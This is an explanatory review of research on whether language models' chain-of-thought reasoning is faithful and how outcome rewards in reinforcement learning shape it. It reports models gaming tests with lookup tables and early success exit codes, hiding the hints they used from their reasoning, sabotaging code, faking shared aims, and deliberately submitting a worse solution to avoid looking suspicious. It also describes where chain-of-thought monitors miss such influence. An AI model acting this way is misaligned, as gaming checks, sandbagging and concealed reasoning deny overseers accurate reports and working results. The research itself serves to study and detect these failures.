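Planted hints and corrupted chains are artificial. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for the same fault in ordinary questions in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model correctly answered no, with the sound argument that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina is in the southern.

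They then asked whether the salt flat is south of the river. The same argument should have led to yes, but the model wrote that places on different continents aren't south of each other in any meaningful sense, and answered no again. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

The model seems to lean towards answering no to questions like this and to find an argument that fits that answer. If so, its answer to the first question is a false positive. A marker who saw only that question would have no reason to suspect this.

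Arcuschin and colleagues wrote 4,834 such pairs, on subjects such as geography and film release dates, and collected ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model did much better on one version than the other and its mistakes fit a general bias towards yes or no. GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.5% of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning on 0.04% (two pairs).

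A more innocent explanation is that rewording a question changes which facts the model recalls. It might give a film one release date in the first answer and another in the second. In the typical model, only the stated facts changed in about half of the unfaithful pairs, but in 18% the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed. The researchers also found signs of the lean inside the models before the reasoning began. They call this evidence preliminary, but rationalization looks like the better explanation for at least some pairs.

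The test would miss a model that had memorized both correct answers and then invented the reasoning, because its answers would never conflict. The test also needs unambiguous questions. Removing ambiguous pairs lowered the range of failure rates from 3.2–19.6% to 0.04–13.5%, and Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs are still ambiguous. The best models fail less often than that, so ambiguous questions could account for their failures.

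Nobody has a definitive measure of faithfulness to check these tests against, as *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) acknowledges. Some researchers have built tasks where they know which intermediate calculations the model must make, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that a test that works on those tasks may not work on others.

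### Whether hard tasks force models to show their reasoning

METR thinks people have drawn too pessimistic a conclusion from the hint experiments. It suggests treating a chain of thought as a scratchpad for working out the answer rather than an account of what influenced it. A model can use a hint such as "a professor thinks the answer is A" without writing anything down, so there is little reason for the hint to appear in the chain of thought. If the hint takes several steps to work out, the model will probably have to write them down.

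To test this, METR gave models maths problems that they had failed ten times out of ten, along with clues to the answers. Some clues were puzzles, such as an email containing a riddle whose solution is 11 and a reply saying that the target answer is 4 more than that. The answers were whole numbers and not multiple choice, so the models were very unlikely to guess them. A correct answer therefore almost certainly came from the clue.

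METR examined 21,272 solutions in which the model couldn't have worked out the clue without written reasoning. It found only three that plausibly hid both the use of the clue and the steps for working it out.

This result depends on a lenient definition of faithfulness. If the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2 and then added 7, METR counts that as faithful because the steps are written out, even though the dream is made up. When METR checked only whether the models mentioned the clue, they did not do so reliably, even on hard clues. So on hard clues a reader can usually see the steps the model took, but can't rely on its written reasoning to show where the answer came from.

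METR also had another AI model, OpenAI's o3, read the solutions without seeing the clues. It detected 99.3% of the solutions that used a clue, and did almost as well when the clues were easy. But it wrongly flagged 3.8% of the solutions that didn't use one. If 10 solutions out of 1,000 used a clue, o3 would catch nearly all of them but also wrongly flag about 38 others. A grader could use it to decide which solutions to check, but not to fail anyone. METR adds that its set-up was artificial, partly because it had to push the models hard to use the clues.

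Emmons and colleagues made a similar argument in 2025, that reasoning becomes visible when a model can't reach the answer without it. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) identify a gap in this argument in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. A model may need to write to reach a diagnosis, for example to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but still be able to take the patient's age into account without writing anything about it.

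They gave Qwen3-8B, a small model, the records of thyroid patients and ten possible diagnoses. They looked at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without a chain of thought. They then removed one fact from the record, such as the patient's sex, and measured how much less often the model was right. If *p* is its success rate with the fact and *q* its rate without it, the share of correct answers that depended on the fact is at least

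$$\frac{p-q}{p}$$

With success rates of 50% and 40%, for example, that would be a fifth. On average, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and an entry about the hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The chains almost never used either fact. Sex may be a good thing to consider in a diagnosis, but a doctor reading the chain wouldn't know that it had made a difference.

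The fact might have affected only the model's final choice, and not the reasoning before it. To check, Bürger and colleagues took reasoning chains written without the fact and added it at the point where the model had settled on an answer. The effect was only about 7% of its full size for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. So the facts seem to have worked mostly by changing what the model wrote, even though it didn't mention them. The method gives averages over many chains, so it can't show which individual chains a fact influenced. The largest model in the study had only 31 billion parameters.

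Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5. In one experiment, a model chose between options such as two airlines, then chose again after the user made a passing remark against its first choice. An AI monitor was told which remark to look for, but it detected the influence in only 12% of the cases where the choice changed. Duzan and Stickland then broke the remark into a long chain of facts. One chain linked the airline to a company that runs it, then to a contractor, then to a fine for withholding overtime pay. The model now had to connect these facts to reach the criticism, and detection rose to 51%.

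That is a big improvement, but about half the cases still went undetected. For the Claude models, the monitor received only a summary of the reasoning, which may have left out some mentions. When the researchers added the kind of instruction a developer might use to reduce bias, detection of the simple remarks fell from 16% to 5%, but the remarks still changed the models' choices.

The hard-task argument is therefore most convincing for long calculations and plans, and much weaker for a single fact or preference that sways a judgement. METR makes a similar distinction, using the example of a model that takes a candidate's race or sex into account when it reads a CV. Graders often worry about this kind of influence. The evidence on leading models is also slightly out of date, since the newest Claude model that Duzan and Stickland tested came out in 2025.

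### Whether an unfaithful explanation is a lie

A lie, in the ordinary sense, is a statement the speaker believes is false and makes in order to deceive. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 was false, but we have no evidence that the model could have given the true one. In the census case, however, internal documents showed officials looking for a reason they could present.

Some models seem to have the information missing from their answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) looked at 10,506 cases in which models followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, the model's reasoning contained words related to the hint but its answer to the user did not. In Young's study, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in its reasoning 93% of the time and never in its answers.

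A user who saw only those answers could easily be misled. But the prompt asked the models to choose an option, not to list everything that influenced them, and leaving something out of a short answer isn't the same as denying it. Both studies also found these mentions by searching for keywords, which can't show whether the model understood that the hint had changed its answer.

In a case from Arcuschin and colleagues that looks more like a lie, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find every *n* for which some positive whole numbers satisfy 2*a*ⁿ + 3*b*ⁿ = 4*c*ⁿ. It tried one set of numbers for *n* = 2, which failed, then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" it had found no solutions for any *n* above 1. The final answer, *n* = 1, is correct, but the text contains no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model judged the step invalid. This shows that it could recognize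 the fault when asked, but not that it did so while writing or meant to deceive anyone.

Calling these explanations false or incomplete is safer than calling them lies. They misinform a grader who relies on them either way, but how to fix the problem depends on whether the model is lying. A model that mentions a hint in its reasoning could learn to repeat it in its answer, but trying to make a model more honest won't help it report a process it has no access to.

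### Unfaithful reasoning before reinforcement learning

Models can learn to ignore their written steps just by imitating text. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) trained tiny models from scratch on two million arithmetic examples. Each example had a question, one line of working and an answer, such as 2 × 9 − 19, then 18 − 19, then 96. The numbers run from 0 to 96 and wrap around like hours on a clock, so −1 becomes 96. The models learned only to predict the next symbol, as language models do in pre-training.

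The researchers put random numbers into some of the questions and some of the working, but left the answers unchanged. A corrupted example might read 2 × 9 − 19, then 25 − 19, then 96. The models therefore learned partly from false positives.

Wang and colleagues tested what a trained model relied on by changing its working and checking its answer. If the working is changed to 25 − 19, a model that follows it will answer 6, while one that ignores it will still give the original answer, 96.

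When few lines of working were corrupted, the models followed them. Wang and colleagues think this is because one subtraction is easier to learn than a multiplication and a subtraction together. Above a certain level of corruption, the models began to skip the working. One model, trained with random numbers in 1% of the questions and 10% of the working, followed its working early in training. Later, its predictions became uncertain whenever the working and the question implied different answers, and in the end it calculated the answer from the question and ignored the working. This happened without any reward for correct answers, because the question had become a better guide to the answer than the working was.

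These models were far smaller than any chatbot, and their reasoning was one line long, so the experiment shows only that the fault can arise this way. Arcuschin and colleagues provide some evidence from a full-sized model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which had only been pre-trained and gave unfaithful answers to 3.25% of their question pairs. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a related model that had also been post-trained, did so on 2.09%. Reinforcement learning therefore can't be the only cause, though it may make the problem better or worse.

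## Whether rewarding correct answers strengthens bad reasoning

Suppose a model in training samples eight solutions to a maths problem. Three reach the right answer by sound reasoning, two reach it by unsound reasoning, and three are wrong. An automatic checker gives each of the five correct answers a reward of 1 and each wrong answer a reward of 0.

Many developers use a training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each solution with the others in its group. It subtracts the group's average reward from the solution's own reward, then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. The result is the solution's advantage:

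$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

Here the average is 5/8, or 0.625, and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each correct solution gets an advantage of 0.375/0.484 = +0.77, and each wrong one gets −0.625/0.484 = −1.29. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so it reinforces the two false positives exactly as much as the three sound solutions.

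Suppose the update makes each correct solution 6% more likely and each wrong one 10% less likely. Sound solutions rise from 37.5% of the model's attempts to 39.75%, and false positives rise from 25% to 26.5%. Sound solutions still make up 60% of the correct answers. Repeating such updates would eventually make the model always right, but 40% of its answers would still come from bad reasoning.

### How sound reasoning can still win

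An update also affects other problems, because a model rewarded for a method becomes more likely to use it elsewhere. This can favour sound reasoning. If unsound reasoning produced all three wrong answers in the example, it gets +0.77 twice and −1.29 three times, an average of −0.46, while sound reasoning averages +0.77.

An idealized rule shows how this plays out over many updates. Let *a* be the success rate of sound reasoning and *g* the success rate of unsound reasoning, as with the pupils earlier. Each update multiplies the probability of each kind of reasoning by *e* to the power of the step size times its success rate, then rescales the two so that they add up to 1. The rescaling cancels out of the ratio between them, which leaves

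$$\left(\frac{\text{sound}}{\text{unsound}}\right)_{\text{new}}=\left(\frac{\text{sound}}{\text{unsound}}\right)_{\text{old}}\times e^{\eta(a-g)}$$

where *η* is the step size, which controls how much each update changes the model.

Suppose a model starts like the invented class of pupils, reasoning soundly 60% of the time and getting 95% of those answers right. The table shows the effect of 100 updates with a step size of 0.1.

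| Training questions | Success rate of unsound reasoning | Growth of the ratio per update | Sound reasoning after 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flawed rule usually fails | 20% | 7.8% | 99.96% |
| The flawed rule usually works | 90% | 0.5% | 71% |
| The flawed rule always works | 100% | −0.5% | 48% |

Outcome reward favours sound reasoning only to the extent that sound reasoning gets more of the training questions right. In the last row, it favours the flawed rule because a model that reasons soundly sometimes makes mistakes.

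Real training can favor sound reasoning less than this rule implies. In Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, how much training strengthens a method also depends on how often the model already uses it, since the model learns little from methods it rarely tries. For example, suppose a model reasons soundly 10% of the time with a 90% success rate, uses a flawed rule 60% of the time with a 50% success rate, and otherwise always fails. Its average success rate is 39%. Sound reasoning beats that average by 51 points and the flawed rule by only 11, but multiplying each margin by how often the model uses the method gives 0.051 for sound reasoning and 0.066 for the flawed rule. Training therefore strengthens the flawed rule more at first, even though it succeeds much less often.

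In this toy model, the method with the highest reward eventually becomes dominant, but training may stop before then. If two methods succeed equally often, the one that starts out more common becomes increasingly so. Geodesic applies this to a model that completes coding tasks either because it wants to help the user or because it wants a high score. Both motives earn the same reward, so the training results look identical whichever one becomes dominant, and the difference shows only in new situations. Geodesic warns that these toy models may not describe real language models.

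The same logic applies to any trait that tends to accompany correct answers. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that an update changes the average level of a trait by

$$\Delta T=\text{Cov}(\omega,s)$$

where *s* measures how much of the trait an answer has and *ω* is the factor by which the update multiplies that answer's probability. The covariance is positive if answers with more of the trait gain more. Biologists know this as the Price equation, which describes how a trait can spread because it goes along with survival, even if it doesn't help the animal survive. In the first example, the trait could be "correct but unsound". The reward never targets it, but its share rises by 1.5 percentage points because those solutions are all correct.

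Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a very small language model. They gave it arithmetic questions with a hint such as "Another person suggested D", made the hints right between 10% and 90% of the time, and rewarded only correct answers. The equation closely matched the measured change in how much wrong hints swayed the model. But the equation is true by definition for a trait that depends only on the text, so the match mainly shows that the researchers could estimate the change from samples.

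### Evidence that the reasoning improves

The most optimistic account of outcome rewards comes from Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They prove that GRPO gives sound reasoning a positive advantage on average, and unsound reasoning a negative one. If a model reasons soundly with probability *p*, its average reward is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*g*. Subtracting that from *a* and from *g*, and dividing by the standard deviation *σ*, gives

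$$\text{sound: }\frac{(1-p)(a-g)}{\sigma}\qquad\text{unsound: }\frac{-p(a-g)}{\sigma}$$

With *p* = 3/8, *a* = 1 and *g* = 2/5, these are the +0.77 and −0.46 from the example. Wen and colleagues conclude that the share of sound reasoning rises with every update.

The proof assumes that sound reasoning succeeds more often than unsound reasoning, that the sampled answers aren't all right or all wrong, and that the model samples many solutions to each problem. Wen and colleagues think pre-training usually makes the first assumption true, but they accept that it can fail if a model has learned false facts or biases that happen to produce right answers. Training would then strengthen the bad reasoning. They add that the proof covers only the training problems and doesn't guarantee improvement on new ones.

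The theorem also covers only sound reasoning's share of all attempts, not its share of correct answers. In the first example, sound reasoning rose from 37.5% to 39.75% of all attempts but stayed at 60% of correct answers. A grader who looked only at correct answers would therefore see no improvement in the reasoning, even if the theorem is true.

Wen and colleagues ran their experiments in response to a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, which compared models before and after RLVR by giving them many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the untrained ones overtook them when both had enough attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that training only helps a model find solutions it could already produce.

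Wen and colleagues suspected that the untrained models were catching up by luck. Guessing whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random gives a 64% chance of hitting the answer to an AIME problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. Wen and colleagues therefore counted a problem as solved only if at least one attempt had both a right answer and sound reasoning. They call this measure CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for chain of thought and *K* is the number of attempts. Mang and colleagues scored their models the same way.

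One study compared the pre-trained base model Qwen2.5-32B with a version further trained on about 17,000 maths problems using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). When only the answer counted, the base model caught up on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems as the number of attempts grew. The RLVR-trained model stayed clearly ahead up to 1,024 attempts when the reasoning also had to be correct.

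One of the untrained model's false positives is a problem about a rhombus with its corners on the curve *x*²/20 − *y*²/24 = 1 and its centre at the origin. The task is to find the largest number that is smaller than the square of the diagonal *BD* for every such rhombus. The right answer is 480, because *BD*² is always greater than 480 but can get as close to it as you like. The model made two mistakes that led it to the same number. It assumed that the rhombus was a square, which would make *BD*² 960, but it also put a corner in the wrong place, which halved its result.

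RLVR's advantage was smaller on two easier sets of maths problems, because the model could already solve most of them by sound reasoning before RLVR, given enough attempts. A smaller model that had already learned from a stronger model's solutions also gained little from RLVR in maths when given many attempts, even when its reasoning was graded as well as its answers.

The results depend on a small AI judge that checked each solution three times. The researchers inspected some of its verdicts by hand, but the checks they describe focus on solutions it had rejected. The study that planted errors in model-written solutions found that AI judges can miss bad reasoning when the answer is right. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model may partly have learned to write reasoning that their judge can't find mistakes in.

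Another of their experiments relies less on the judge. They trained fresh copies of the original model to imitate solutions from different stages of RLVR, and the copies trained on later solutions improved more. This was also true for solutions in which the judge had found errors. A copy trained on the final model's solutions got nearly as many AIME answers right on a single attempt as the final model itself. This is good evidence that the reasoning became more useful, though reasoning can help a model reach right answers even if some of it is unsound.

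Researchers still disagree about whether RLVR gives models new abilities. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that adjusting features inside the original model that mostly concern formatting recovered about 80% of the gain from RL. It concludes that RL mainly draws out existing tendencies. If so, outcome rewards can strengthen sound reasoning only in a model that already reasons soundly some of the time.

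### Lucky answers early and late in training

Wen and colleagues also tracked the model's reasoning during training. On problems that the model learned to answer correctly almost every time, the share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose, but its median was only about 70% after 400 training steps.

By then the outcome reward could do little about the other 30%. If all eight solutions to a problem reach the correct answer, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing more from that problem. Its remaining false positives persist unless training on other problems changes them.

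Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, found less improvement. They trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model with an outcome reward and had a larger model judge its reasoning. The smaller model's accuracy rose steadily, but throughout training it reached about 30% of its correct answers by unsound reasoning. We would expect this if training mostly made the model more likely to repeat solutions that already gave correct answers, whether or not their reasoning was sound.

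This conflicts with Wen and colleagues' finding that the share of sound reasoning rises. Both groups trained on the same collection of maths problems and measured nearly the same thing, but they started from different models and used different judges. Either difference could explain the conflict. Both groups agree that a model can learn to answer its training questions well while about 30% of its correct answers still have flawed reasoning.

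Ding and colleagues think false positives help a model early in training and hold it back later. A model that still rarely reasons soundly gets more rewards to learn from if false positives count as correct. In one experiment, they treated false positives as wrong answers from the start. The model improved more slowly at first but ended with clearly better scores on AIME 2024 than a model trained with the ordinary outcome reward.

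They therefore designed a reward that treats false positives differently as training goes on. A sound correct solution gets 1, a false positive gets 0, and a wrong answer gets −1. A false positive has a positive advantage when wrong answers outnumber sound solutions, because the average reward is then below 0, and a negative advantage when sound solutions outnumber wrong answers. The table shows each false positive's advantage in three groups of eight solutions.

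| Sound | False positives | Wrong | Ordinary outcome reward | FAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | +1.29 | +0.71 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | +0.77 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | +0.38 | −0.71 |

With this reward, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 42.4% on AIME 2024, compared with 38.9% for the same model trained with the ordinary reward. The judge classified 7.1% of its correct answers on that test as false positives, down from 15.5%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions where guessing is easier, the share fell only from 45.7% to 42.0%.

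The same judge had labelled the training data for the smaller model that detected false positives during training, so the FAPO model may partly have learned to produce answers that judge accepts. People checked 20 correct answers from each model on each of three tests and found 15 false positives among the ordinary model's 60 answers and 9 among the FAPO model's 60. This is consistent with the judge's results, but the sample is small.

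Another result casts some doubt on how useful lucky answers are early in training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, Ding and colleagues tried a harsher version that starts discouraging false positives when there is one sound solution for every two wrong ones. It scored 39.6, compared with 36.8 for the standard version and 32.1 for the ordinary reward. Lucky answers may still help at the very beginning, but in that model they seem to stop helping sooner than the standard version allows for.

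### When the answer doesn't need the reasoning

Improving a model's written reasoning helps little if its answer doesn't depend on that reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured two properties that one might expect RLVR to improve.

They call the first causal importance. It extends the test in which Lanham and colleagues cut off a model's reasoning early and asked for its answer. Yu and colleagues cut the chain of thought after every token and recorded how likely the model then was to give its final answer. The score is

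$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,p_T)$$

where *T* is the number of tokens in the chain, *p*ₖ is the probability of the final answer after the first *k* tokens, and JS (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) measures how different two probabilities are. If the model is already 90% sure of its answer before it starts writing and stays 90% sure, the score is zero.

The second property, sufficiency, is whether a reader could work out the answer from the reasoning alone. Yu and colleagues removed the stated answer from the chain and gave the rest to another AI model, once with the question and once without it. The chain scores 1 if the second model gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because a chain can pass with steps missing.

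They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on 40 kinds of puzzle, such as rotating grids of numbers, counting the 1s in binary numbers and solving small sudokus. Accuracy generally rose, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks where accuracy improved by less than that.

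On geometry problems, the trained model wrote out slopes, equations and the point where two lines met. On problems about rearranging a grid, its answers improved, but its reasoning shrank to a vague plan that left out what the grid looked like after each step.

Yu and colleagues suspected that the model could solve some of the puzzles without writing out any reasoning, so they trained another copy to answer immediately. On tasks where both scores ended up very low, the copy that answered immediately was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average. On the other tasks, the copy that reasoned was 18 points more accurate.

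This fits the growth rule. If a model can solve a puzzle without using the reasoning it writes, good and bad reasoning will earn the same reward, so the reward won't favour good reasoning. It also fits METR's argument that models are more likely to show their reasoning when they need it to reach the answer.

Yu and colleagues' results are compatible with Wen and colleagues', because neither of the measures Yu and colleagues used tests whether the reasoning is sound. Striking out the sixes could score well on both, and a sound proof would score zero for causal importance if the model already knew the answer. The tasks also differed, and few people or models can solve a competition maths problem without writing anything down.

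### Reasoning that contradicts the answer

*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying change in models that read images. A model learned to count objects and judge their positions, with nearly all of its reward based on the final answer. Its accuracy rose during training, but its answers generally matched the conclusions of its written reasoning less reliably, as judged by a second model.

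Zhao and colleagues call this match faithfulness, but point out that it doesn't show what happened inside the model. A mismatch is stronger evidence than a match, as with the models that drive cars.

They also tested five existing models that other researchers had trained with RL. When they began a model's reasoning with a false statement about the picture, the model sometimes continued from that statement but still answered correctly. Judged on accuracy alone, the models that best resisted the false statements would have looked the most trustworthy, but their reasoning contradicted their answers most often.

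This result comes closer to contradicting Wen and colleagues' findings. Their judge should also reject a solution whose reasoning leads to a different answer, so the two studies' measures overlap on this point, yet the trends are opposite. The most likely explanation is again that the tasks differ. A model that can answer by looking at the picture has little to gain from writing out good reasoning. When Zhao and colleagues suppressed the written reasoning of the five models, accuracy changed by less than two percentage points in 21 of 25 comparisons.

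The decline may not be inevitable. Models from OpenAI and Google, including o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, contradicted themselves much less often, and Zhao and colleagues think the problem comes from how researchers currently train open models. The team's own training runs also varied so much that runs differing only in their random starting conditions sometimes diverged more than runs on different training data.

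### Teaching models to use their reasoning

Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to show the model good reasoning before RLVR began. For eight kinds of puzzle on which both scores had fallen close to zero, they had a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, explain solutions as if to a student. The small model learned to imitate the explanations but not the final answers.

Even a few examples helped. Without examples, causal importance fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 during RLVR, and accuracy levelled off at around 30%. With 64 examples, causal importance reached about 0.4, and a reader could work out the answer from about 65% of the chains. Larger sets of examples also led to higher accuracy, roughly 50–63%. The outcome reward was the same each time, which supports the idea that the starting point matters.

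The second remedy was to add one of the two scores to the reward:

$$r=r_{\text{out}}+\alpha\,\text{SR}\qquad\text{or}\qquad r=r_{\text{out}}+\beta\,\text{CIR}$$

Here SR is sufficiency, CIR is causal importance, and *α* and *β* are their respective weights. Rewarding either property generally improved the other too, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise its sufficiency score just by repeating the question in its reasoning, so Yu and colleagues also removed any paraphrase of the question before scoring, and the improvement remained.

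Neither addition makes the reasoning sound. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for questions that require combining facts from several documents. A checker compares each step with the evidence needed for the answer. In a correct solution, training reinforces supported steps fully and unsupported ones less, so the steps of a lucky answer would no longer all get the same +0.77. Compared with earlier RLVR methods, this raised correct answers by 1.6 percentage points and cut made-up answers by 4.7. It works only where the trainers know in advance which evidence the answer requires.

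*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) avoids the need for a checker by keeping the outcome reward the same and changing how it updates the model.

Zhao and colleagues gave credit only when an answer was correct and matched the written reasoning, which kept the two consistent. But when they also trained the model on captions and opening lines of reasoning that were sometimes right and sometimes misleading, it learned to follow the right ones for easy credit instead of learning to tell them from the misleading ones by looking at the picture.

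## When a model learns to satisfy the grader

Following captions because they are often right is a shortcut that works in training but fails on new cases. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites two well-known examples of such shortcuts. One program, trained on a video game in which the reward was a coin at the right-hand end of the level, learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Another learned to spot pneumonia on X-rays by recognizing which hospital had taken them.

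A deceptive habit is one of shaping output to make a grader believe something false. Neither program did this, but Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model. The model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Bad results alone can't show whether a model has a brittle habit or has learned to satisfy the grader. A brittle habit should stay the same when only the grader changes, just as a pupil who strikes out shared digits will do it whether or not the teacher reads her working. If the behaviour does change, the model is responding to the grader. To call that deception, we would also need evidence that the model had the true information and presented something else. In the Mythos case, the model's own reasoning showed both, but researchers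 rarely have such evidence.

Brittle habits are common in reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested agents from more than 100 training sequences in over 250 unfamiliar environments to study which goals the agents would pursue.

### How an imperfect check turns luck into reward hacking

When a maths problem has a known answer, a false positive still ends in the right answer. In programming, the answer is a program, and the checker tries it on only a few inputs, so an incorrect program can pass. Suppose a model has to repair a program that finds the largest number in a list, and the tests use the lists [3, 7, 2] and [5, 1]. The model can write a lookup table that returns 7 for the first list and 5 for the second. Both outputs are false positives because they are correct with no reasoning behind them. The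 program is useless because it has no answer for any other list, such as [4, 9]. This is reward hacking, which means earning reward by satisfying the grader but not the purpose of the task.

Training can favour the lookup table, which never fails the tests. Suppose honest repairs pass 60% of the time, and the model initially writes a lookup table in 1 of every 100 attempts. With the growth rule and step size of 0.1 from the previous section, honest repairs fall from 99% of attempts to 64% after 100 updates and 3% after 200.

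*Faithfulness as Information Flow* describes a similar experiment. The researchers trained Google's small Gemma models to repair faulty programs, showed them some of the tests, and rewarded them for passing those. The pass rate on the visible tests soon approached 100%, while the pass rate on hidden tests levelled off at about 32% and lookup tables became more common. With ordinary training, the models almost never mentioned the lookup tables in their reasoning.

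That reasoning would mislead anyone who relied on it, but this is weak evidence that the model has a habit of deceiving. The reward depended only on the tests, so the model got no extra reward for leaving the table out of its reasoning. More likely, the model kept writing about bugs the way programmers do, and training did not discourage this.

In another of the study's experiments, arithmetic questions came with a guess attributed to a professor, which was right 75% of the time. The model's accuracy levelled off near 75%, the same as if it had copied the guess every time. It followed wrong guesses more and more often but seldom mentioned them. A third model trained on ordinary maths without hints. The researchers later gave it wrong hints, and the longer it had trained, the less often it acknowledged the ones it followed.

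The researchers then changed the training so that only the reasoning part of the text contributed directly to each update. The models still wrote lookup tables, but the tables appeared in their reasoning much more often. The maths model followed wrong hints about as often as before, but its reasoning now included the hint in roughly 90% of those cases. By contrast, penalizing visible bad reasoning can remove evidence of the behaviour from the reasoning without stopping the behaviour.

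If the grader judges prose instead of running tests, a model can earn reward by making false claims. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 as an auditor that looks for hidden faults in other models. They first tried two rewards, one for how concerning the findings looked and one based on target models with a planted fault. With these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established.

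This is closer to deception than the lookup table was, because the false statements themselves earned the reward. But the auditor may not have had any idea that there was a judge to fool, since training could have strengthened its alarming language either way.

Rosu and Wang got better results when a judge compared two investigations of the same target and half of the training used harmless targets. The auditor then scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms and 72.7 for audit quality. Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model, scored 68.0 for audit quality.

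### What else spreads when hacks earn reward

Cheating on tests can leave people with code that doesn't work, but it would be a bigger problem if it also made a model behave badly elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They told a pre-trained model about ways to cheat, either in extra training documents or in the prompt, then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. Passing the tests earned the reward even if the model had cheated. One way to cheat was to end the program early with the exit code that signals success.

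The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals, and pretend to share its developers' aims. When it worked as a coding assistant, it sometimes attempted sabotage, including in the code for the study. The coding tasks hadn't rewarded these other behaviors. Standard safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved on tasks that used tools.

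How far the misbehaviour spread depended on how the researchers described the task. When the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. A plausible explanation is that rewarding a forbidden hack also trains the model to do what it shouldn't, whereas a model with permission to cheat is only following instructions.

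Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation prompting as a partial remedy that can still lead to undesirable behaviour. They cite a 2026 study by Dubiński and colleagues in which common remedies could hide the misbehaviour until something in the prompt triggered it.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that bad behaviour can spread. A model may also behave well only because it expects a grader to reward good behaviour. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call a model a reward-seeker to the extent that it acts on what it believes its grader rewards. A belief here is just information that the model acts on. As long as the grader rewards what people want, ordinary tests can't distinguish a reward-seeker from a model that is trying to help.

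They therefore changed the models' beliefs about the grader. They used a language model to write thousands of false documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader preferred one way of building Python lists and users preferred another. The second set swapped these preferences. They trained one copy of a model on each set, then gave both copies the same programming tasks. If each copy writes in the style its grader supposedly likes, the model is following the grader's preferences over the users'.

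The researchers could have put the grader's preference in the prompt, but models may recognize that as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognized the test and submitted the code that users supposedly wanted. The documents also had to describe two parties in conflict, because when they described only one, the models tended to assume that everyone else agreed with it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European law required a certain style, and concluded that the leadership must want that style too.

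To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still sided slightly with the grader on average. The original model already favoured the grader, and the researchers think their extra training was too weak to reverse this. Their explanation is reasonable, but it means the method is better at showing how a model changes than whom it favours overall.

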